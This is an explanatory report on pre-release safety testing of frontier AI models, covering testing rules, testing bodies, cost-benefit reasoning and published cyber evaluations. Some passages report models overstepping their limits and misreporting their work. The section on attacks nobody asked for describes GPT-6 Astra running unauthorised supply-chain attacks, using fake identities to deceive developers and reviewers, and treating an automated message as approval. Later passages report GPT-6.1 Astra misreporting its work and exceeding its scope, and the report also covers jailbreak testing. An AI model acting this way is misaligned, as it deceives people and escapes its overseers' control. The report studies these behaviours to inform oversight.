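# Pre-release safety testing of AI models: the rules, the lobbying against them and the case for each side

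## What pre-release testing is and how a testing rule is built

Pre-release testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before customers or the public can use it. Many documents call this pre-deployment evaluation. The company that built the model does most of the testing. Government institutes and private organisations do some too, usually because the company has agreed to give them access. A testing rule is a law, order or agreement that sets who tests and what happens if the result is bad. Some testing duties are already law in the European Union and in California, New York and Illinois, the three states that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The current US federal scheme is voluntary.

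### The terms

The Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* defines a frontier model simply as the most advanced AI model available at any given time. In practice, people use the term for the handful of most advanced models. In the spring of 2026, these included Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first gave only to a few partners. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so they use the computing power that went into training, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do in a test.

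A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. For example, testers put the model inside a copy of a company's network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes without help. A safeguard test measures whether the protections around the model stop people from getting dangerous help from it. Testers might send the model two hundred disguised requests for attack code and count how many get a useful answer. A model can raise concern on only one of these tests, such as when it has dangerous abilities but refuses every request, or when it refuses nothing but can't do anything dangerous.

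Red-teaming serves either purpose. Testers play the attacker and try whatever they can think of. For example, a tester might pose as a network administrator who has lost a password and coax the model, message by message, into breaking into an account.

Internal use is a developer's own use of a model before or without release. For example, a company might use a new model to write its software for two months before any customer hears of the model. Release is when people outside the company can use the model, for instance in a public chatbot. Developers often release a model in stages, first to chosen partners and later to everyone else. The release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot be undone, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

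### The testing bodies

The main testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it looks for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and as of May 2026 it had no permanent standing in law. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press figures in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By November 2026 its official name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as given in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), though the older initials are still in use.

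The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for safety and security risks before release. Developers take part voluntarily there too, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm memorandum, describes the British government's role as more institutionalised than the American one. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which imposes binding duties on them. The Office can demand a developer's documents and evaluate a model itself.

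Third-party evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test a model or audit the developer's own tests. METR, a private nonprofit, is one such evaluator. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that METR gets access to models at OpenAI and Anthropic before release and receives computing credits from the companies it works with.

### From the end of training to release

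Suppose a developer finishes training a model, Heron, on 1 March. Heron has by then learned most of what it will ever learn. It still has few safeguards, so this is a good time to test its capabilities, because refusals are unlikely to hide what it can do. The developer's own staff run these tests first. They may also start using Heron internally during these weeks, possibly before any outsider has seen it.

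Over the rest of March the developer trains Heron to refuse dangerous requests and builds filters around it. These safeguards can now be tested, and the developer's staff again go first. A government institute can start testing at this stage, or earlier if the developer allows it. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, that its agreements support testing in classified settings, and that evaluators from across the government may take part. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. A third-party evaluator such as METR can test Heron during the same weeks, using whatever version and computing time the developer provides.

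In late April, the developer gives Heron to selected partners, perhaps banks and software firms that want to find security flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The public gets it in May. CAISI's agreements also cover testing after release, and if the developer substantially modifies Heron in the summer, the earlier results may no longer apply. At each of these stages, outside testers depend on the developer for access unless a rule requires the developer to provide it.

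### Six choices

The drafters of a testing rule must settle which models it covers, which dangers the tests look for, who does the testing, how long the testers have, who decides on the result, and what happens to a developer that disobeys. They can weaken the rule through any one of these choices, even if the others look strict.

A testing rule can define its coverage by a developer's revenue or by a model's abilities. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes regular audits for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June bases coverage on a model's abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation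 and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, determines which models have cyber abilities above a classified threshold. These are called "covered frontier models".

A revenue threshold exempts a small company even if its model is strong. If the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot check which models it covers. The White House finalised the testing framework under the order in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the framework's coverage among the questions nobody outside could answer. A lawmaker can weaken this part of a rule by raising the threshold or exempting new versions of old models.

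The list of dangers to test for can be short or long. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the federal tests as cybersecurity assessments. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, has a longer list. It covers both serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Nobody has to test for a danger that isn't on the list, however good the other tests are.

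The tester can be the developer, a government agency or a private organisation. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would have the NSA do the testing. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would give the work to private "independent verification organizations" certified by CAISI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A law that requires an outside tester can look strong on paper but be weak in practice if the developer picks the tester, pays it and chooses which version of the model it sees.

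Testing rules differ in how long testing lasts, when audits happen and when the rules take effect. The federal order provides for government access for up to 30 days before the developer passes the model to other trusted partners, so two days of access would also comply. The American AI Security Act has a 30-day evaluation that can be extended by another 30. Audits follow a regular schedule, twice a year in the June draft, so a model could be released the week after the auditors leave. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

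A testing rule also has to settle who decides what happens after a bad result. Under the federal order, the developer decides, because Trump expressly ruled out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The American AI Security Act falls in between. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline. If a bill like this said "must consider" instead of "must carry out", the recommendations would be only advisory.

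The remaining choice is what happens to a developer that stays out or cheats. If nothing happens, complying with the other five is effectively voluntary. Levi and colleagues find no penalty in the federal order for a developer that stays out, but they warn that it may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or wants to be a trusted partner. The EU's AI Act carries significant penalties. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

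### Four strengths of rule

Depending on how its drafters settle those choices, a rule comes out at one of roughly four strengths.

| Strength | What the developer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nothing; it may let a government test the model early | Executive Order 14409; the agreements with CAISI and UK AISI |
| Disclosure duty | Publish or report how it tested the model | California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) |
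| Audit duty | Let an outside organisation check the model or the developer's own tests | The Obernolte and Trahan draft of June 2026 |
| Approval rule | Wait for clearance from an authority or licensed tester before release | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill of late 2026 |

A model fails a cyber test by performing too well. Suppose Heron fails in March by breaking into a simulated company network from start to finish with no human help, which crosses the danger threshold the developer set in advance.

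Under voluntary access, the government may never hear of this, because the developer need not show Heron to anyone. If the developer does show it to CAISI, the testers there see the same break-in and tell the developer, which may then add safeguards, hold the model back, or release it in May as planned. The decision is formally the developer's, but a government can still pressure a company. CNBC reported in July 2026, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the latest models, although a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. Conner calls the arrangement de facto licensing.

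Under a disclosure duty, Heron can still go on sale in May, but the developer has to account for its testing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how this works under SB 53. The company designs its own risk practices and discloses the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify its claims. Heron's developer would break such a law by hiding or misreporting what it had to disclose, but not merely by selling a model that can break into networks. How much the public learns about the break-in depends on how detailed the disclosure must be. Ziosi says California has to settle this, among other things, as it starts to apply the law.

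Under an audit duty, outside auditors check the developer's conduct and can contradict its account. The June draft would require the developer to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous. The auditors would compare the plan with what the developer did. If the plan required extra safeguards for any model past a threshold, and Heron crossed one and was released without them, the auditors could record a breach. An audit duty alone gives them no power to stop the release, and with two audits a year they might arrive after it.

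Companies can also agree to an audit that no law requires. Signatories of the Trump administration's AI accord, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A single bill can include requirements of different strengths. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which took over the safety provisions of the June draft, as combining outside review with published information, risk plans and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues add that under the bill's revised version of late 2026, the government could also block a dangerous model.

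Under an approval rule, Heron stays off the market. The MONITOR Act would have private verifiers examine the model, and the developer could not release it without approval. The developer therefore works on Heron further, perhaps adding a filter that catches requests for attack code, and applies again. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well as before release, so it would apply to Heron earlier, in March.

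A power to block a release is weaker than a requirement of approval because it has no effect unless the authority acts. If the government never reviews Heron, the developer must keep waiting under an approval rule, but can release the model on schedule under a bare power to block. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer would have to wait until the review period ended, after 30 days or 60 with the extension, and could then release Heron without the government having examined the break-in.

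## Why governments would require a test before release

Most software reaches customers without outside examination. People who want a different rule for frontier models argue that some of the harm falls on people who never bought the model, that the developer knows more about the model than buyers or regulators do, that some of the damage is permanent, and that a developer that tests for longer than its rivals loses business to them.

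### Outsiders, hidden knowledge and permanent harm

Suppose a criminal uses Heron to break into a hospital's network. The hospital never bought Heron and had no say in how long its developer tested it. The developer keeps the subscription fee, the criminal keeps the ransom, and the hospital pays for the damage. Economists call a cost like the hospital's an externality. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify frontier models much as the United States certifies aircraft, describes AI risks as spread across whole populations while developers and users collect most of the rewards. It concludes that the way to correct this is mainly through direct government regulation. The claim is weaker for everyday faults. If Heron writes bad code for a paying customer, the customer can complain or switch, so the developer has its own reasons to fix the problem.

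The developer has the training records, the early version of the model without safeguards and the result of every test it ran, while a buyer sees only the finished product. A regulator can't easily redo the developer's work, because nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, by Hatheway's estimate, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector.

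Developers sometimes don't know what dangers their models pose, so a duty to disclose what they know isn't enough, which is an argument for a duty to test. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out that a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power, while particular skills can improve quite suddenly, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute this. Users have also got more out of released models than the developers expected, for instance by asking a model to reason step by step.

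The case for testing before release is clearest when the harm can be permanent, such as when copies of a model's trained parameters, or weights, can't be recalled. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Using a trained model also costs far less than creating one, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than could build it. In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues still call open release a potentially important public good, and suggest holding back only models with potentially dangerous abilities until developers can show how to release them safely.

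A model that stays on its developer's own servers can do permanent harm too, if it helps someone make and spread a pathogen. Thieves could also copy the weights from those servers months before release, and a test just before release wouldn't prevent that. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found current security at AI companies insufficient.

### Does competition shorten testing?

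Suppose Heron's developer and its main rival would each like to test for eight weeks, and would do so if the other did too. If only one does, the other sells first, so each tests for two weeks. A rule that binds both removes this reason to hurry. This claim can now be checked against the record of how companies have behaved.

*Certified Safe* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI pressured its safety team to speed through testing to meet a 2024 launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time, which Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarizes as a cut from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but by 2025 sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, whose headline quotes a current tester. *OpenAI cuts back on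 AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and that the testing had become less thorough.

These three articles all relay one newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Less time also doesn't necessarily mean less testing. Four days after the report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated tests, built to keep pace with more frequent model updates, alongside slower examinations by experts. Automation could explain some of the weeks cut from testing, but not why the newspaper's sources also described fewer resources for reducing risks.

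In the same announcement, OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These are real restraints, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The clause shows that the company expected competitive pressure on its safeguards, though not that it gave in to any.

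Anthropic, a leading developer, has given competition as its own reason for promising less on safety. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, came out in September 2023. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

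Anthropic changed its promise on the basis of a forecast, since its policy concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. It also points to a footnote in the previous version, which already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely anyway. The new policy still promises a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises a delay if all of Anthropic's close competitors can make that argument and its own protections fall short of theirs.

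Competition wasn't the only reason. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed test results too ambiguous to persuade anyone else, an anti-regulatory political climate, and future safeguards that might be impossible for a single company to build. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because passing would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any company that interprets its own tests has this problem, even if it has no rivals.

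Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to carry out the policy's industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Williams and Freund think that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

OpenAI provides evidence on the other side. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent groups to test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical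 cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new requirements slow down releases.

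So a company in a fierce race can slow down by choice. But OpenAI did most of this after July, when one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the breach wasn't the only reason. The record supports the modest claim that competition weakens what developers promise and has probably shortened some tests, though a bad enough scare can have the opposite effect. A legal duty to test would matter most when there hasn't been a recent scare.

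### When a test is worth its cost

Even if all four claims are right, a particular test may cost more than it saves. A test is worth requiring when:

**chance the model is dangerous × chance the test detects it × harm avoided > cost of testing + cost of delay + cost of wrongly held models**

"Harm avoided" means only the harm that the requirement itself prevents. It is zero if the developer would have run the same test anyway or releases the model unchanged after a bad result, and small if a rival already sells an equally dangerous model.

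Every figure in this example is invented. Heron has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, a dangerous Heron would do $20 billion of harm, and the test catches half of all dangerous models. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $100 million. The testers charge $5 million, and 30 days of delay at $2 million a day cost $60 million. The test also wrongly fails 2 percent of safe models, at a cost of $500 million each time, which adds about $10 million. The costs total about $75 million, which is less than the expected saving, so the test is worth requiring.

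The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the invented example | Expected saving | Total cost | Worth requiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $75 million | Yes |
| The testers charge twice as much | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |
| The delay lasts 60 days | $100 million | $135 million | No |
| The test wrongly fails 10 percent of safe models | $100 million | $115 million | No |
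| The test catches 30 percent of dangerous models | $60 million | $75 million | No |
| The chance of danger is 0.5 percent | $50 million | $75 million | No |
| The harm would be $200 billion | $1 billion | $75 million | Yes |
| The developer can withdraw Heron after the first $1 billion of harm | $5 million | $75 million | No |

The testers' fee hardly affects whether the test is worth requiring. Delay, false alarms and the quality of the test can each change that, but people can estimate them. Nobody has a good way to measure the chance and size of a catastrophe. Estimates can differ a hundredfold, so two people who agree on every cost can still disagree about the rule. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm from a catastrophe would have to be $1.5 trillion for this test to pay for itself. The same arithmetic supports testing only frontier models, since dangerous abilities are more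 likely to appear in them.

The last row shows that the test's value depends on whether the developer can recall the model. If the developer hosts Heron and can withdraw it after the first $1 billion of damage, the test saves only its share of that $1 billion. If Heron is open-weight, the developer can't recall it, so the full $20 billion is at stake and the same test passes.

If lawsuits and lost customers would cost Heron's developer only $1 billion of the $20 billion, the test would save it an expected $5 million. That is just enough to pay the testers and far too little to cover the delay. The developer also counts every customer who goes to a rival during the delay as a loss, although that customer still gets a model and society loses little. A developer acting sensibly in its own interests could therefore skip a test that is worth $25 million to society as a whole.

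### Drugs and aircraft

Supporters of approval rules often point to medicines. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* traces to these deaths the 1938 law that required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

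The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to turn a drug down. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and added a requirement for clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. The review period in the American AI Security Act looks more like the one in the 1938 law.

To get an aircraft certified, a manufacturer proposes a design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and together they agree on a list of tests that would show it meets federal safety rules. These include loading a prototype to see what it can bear and flying it in a wide range of conditions. Once the FAA has verified the results, the manufacturer may build and sell that design. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar process for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The regulator would first authorise the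 training, then write the requirements for release while training is under way. The developer would plan an experiment to meet each requirement.

Some of this carries over well to AI models. The maker has to produce evidence before the sale, and someone else checks it. The checkers would have few products to examine, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. The 1937 case also illustrates the risk of letting a company choose its own tests.

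It is hard to decide what a safety test of a general AI model should show, because the model has no single intended use. A drug is meant for a stated disease, dose and type of patient, so a trial can measure whether those patients get better or worse. An airliner also has a defined use, which is to carry people through the air. A general model can draft both a company's newsletter and a propagandist's leaflets, and whether the writing does harm depends on facts about the user that testers can't see. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test exhaustively for everything such a model might do.

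A model can also change after its test, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Customers can make a model more capable by training it further on their own data or connecting it to new tools. People also work hard to get around a model's safeguards, while aircraft designers mostly have to worry about weather, wear and mistakes. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the main obstacles include writing a complete list of requirements for release and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. Drug and aircraft regulators have had decades to work these out.

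Despite these objections, testers can check whether Heron breaks into a particular kind of network or helps a novice through the steps of making a particular weapon, though they can't certify that it is safe in general. Such checks are closer to loading an aircraft wing until it bends. A pass would mean that competent people looked for a few named dangers and didn't find them. It wouldn't show how often they would miss one.

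Anderljung and colleagues argue that licences for development may be a useful addition to licences for release. They use the example of aviation in the United States, where a manufacturer needs a special certificate just to fly an experimental aircraft, because a prototype can crash on people before it is sold. The Hugging Face breach fits their argument because the model responsible was unreleased, so a check just before release would have come too late.

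They would still reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing existing models could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that hasty rules could lock in poor requirements, and that a regulator without enough expert staff could end up serving the companies it regulates. OpenAI's statement about Astra suggests that the risk condition is much closer to being met than it was in 2023, but it doesn't address whether regulators are ready.

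### Liability, insurance and monitoring

A government could instead let developers release what they like and make them pay for any damage. This works better than a test when the victim can show what caused the loss and the developer can afford to pay. Suppose a supplier's AI agent deletes a shop's order records, and the shop uses the logs to prove what happened and sues for its $40,000 loss. Nobody had to predict the accident, and developers of harmless models paid nothing. If liability depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, the threat of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to test their models and keep the results.

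The hospital from earlier would have a much harder case to prove, because it would have to show that the attacker used Heron, that Heron made a difference, and that the developer should pay for a criminal's act. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions would seem to help the shop more than the hospital, since in the hospital's case Heron did what its user asked. Liability also gives a company no reason to prevent harm beyond what the company is worth. A company worth $10 billion loses everything whether it causes $10 billion of harm or $200 billion.

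Compulsory insurance would solve part of that problem. A developer too small to pay a large claim would still have to pay a premium, and the insurer, with its own money at risk, might demand tests that no legislator had thought of. Insurance suits frequent, moderate losses, such as wrong refunds by customer-service agents, because the insurer can use past claims to set a price. There are few past claims for catastrophic cyberattacks by AI models, and one flaw could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. An insurer would probably cap the policy, leaving outsiders to bear any losses above the cap.

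Monitoring after release finds things that laboratory tests miss. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a developer must put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do. For a hosted model whose likely misuse builds up gradually, such as spam or petty fraud, monitoring is the better tool. The developer can see the pattern, block the accounts and adjust the safeguards without making honest customers wait a month for the product. Monitoring does much less against an attack that is over in an afternoon. And once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer see how people use it, so any check that could keep it from people who would misuse it has to come before release.

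## What pre-release tests find and what they miss

In the invented Heron example, a test was worth requiring if it caught half of dangerous models, but not if it caught only 30 percent. Nobody can measure that share for a real test, because they would have to know about the dangerous models it missed. But testers have published a good deal about particular models, mostly on hacking, where it is fairly easy to check whether the model succeeded.

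### Breaking into simulated networks

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

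The network was a fairly easy target. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions, but couldn't say whether the model would get into well-defended ones.

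UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belongs to a fictional research company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate zones, protection software on the machines and no planted route for an attacker to find. To pass the test, the model had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

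OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved the simulation by 1 December, when UK AISI published the results. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs for each. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and a later UK AISI post give slightly different figures for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Cooling Tower, also in the table, is a simulated network with industrial control systems.

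| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
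| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 successes to 6 in ten attempts probably wasn't luck, because the newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to solve. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck on their own, since at the usual 95 percent confidence, 3 successes in 10 fit a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. On Zero Energy, the gap between the older and newer OpenAI models is too wide to be luck.

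Zero Energy was still easier than a real company in some ways. No security staff were watching, and UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

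Irregular, a private testing company, gives models real software and hardware to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

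These tests are good at showing that a model has an ability. A model that breaks into Zero Energy without help can break into at least one fairly secure network. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, since it might succeed with more time or better tools.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI also tested in a simulation whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts harmful code into software that other people will install. UK AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

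Astra invented identities to deceive software developers. When security reviewers correctly flagged its code, it posted comments from fake accounts arguing against them. It often asked for permission before an attack, and an automated message told it to decide for itself. It sometimes treated that message as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the message probably didn't come from a human. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

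OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, rates Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. By UK AISI's figures, Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol.

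Both results can be right, because a model may behave well in ordinary coding work and badly when an attack would help it finish a hacking task. But the model would have shown an improvement under a rule that let the developer choose the test and a sharp decline under one that relied on UK AISI. UK AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, so the first customers couldn't take them into account.

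### Fixes before launch, and a release that testing stopped

Supporters of government testing say it gets flaws fixed. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in December 2025 that the government works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. He didn't name a model or a flaw, so outsiders can't check his claim against a particular launch.

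Indirect evidence suggests that safeguards have improved. UK AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass every system they tested in some way. Their feedback may have contributed to the improvement, but developers also had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards.

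OpenAI says it found before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra that the model had become worse at resisting jailbreaks in some respects, so it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes this account from the company's safety document and calls the problem partly mitigated.

The clearest example of testing that stopped a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work to the user.

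So a developer can find a problem before release and cancel the launch because of it. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision, and it could have released the model anyway. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, nearly two months after the company dropped 6.1. By OpenAI's own account, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A failure to report honestly was one of the two reasons OpenAI had held back 6.1. OpenAI may well have judged the remaining problem much smaller, but outsiders have no fixed standard to compare it with.

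### What a clean result proves

Suppose a test finds nothing wrong. If a model fails in a share *p* of all runs, the chance that *n* independent runs contain no failure is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

The largest failure rate that still fits a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For a small *p*, the solution is very close to:

**p = 3/n**

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. The upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Suppose testers give the model Heron 300 varied tasks and it never does anything dangerous. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 percent. If people then use Heron 5 million times a day, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 50,000 failures a day.

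Testers would need about 15 million clean runs to show with the same confidence that Heron fails less than once a day. At $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 15 million would cost about $2.5 billion. Many tests cost far less, but tests of long, independent work are among the most expensive and among the most relevant to a break-in.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn much less from 300 rewordings of one request than from 300 different requests. Real use also includes attackers, who keep looking for a request that works and then reuse it, so even a very low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of how well the model resists them.

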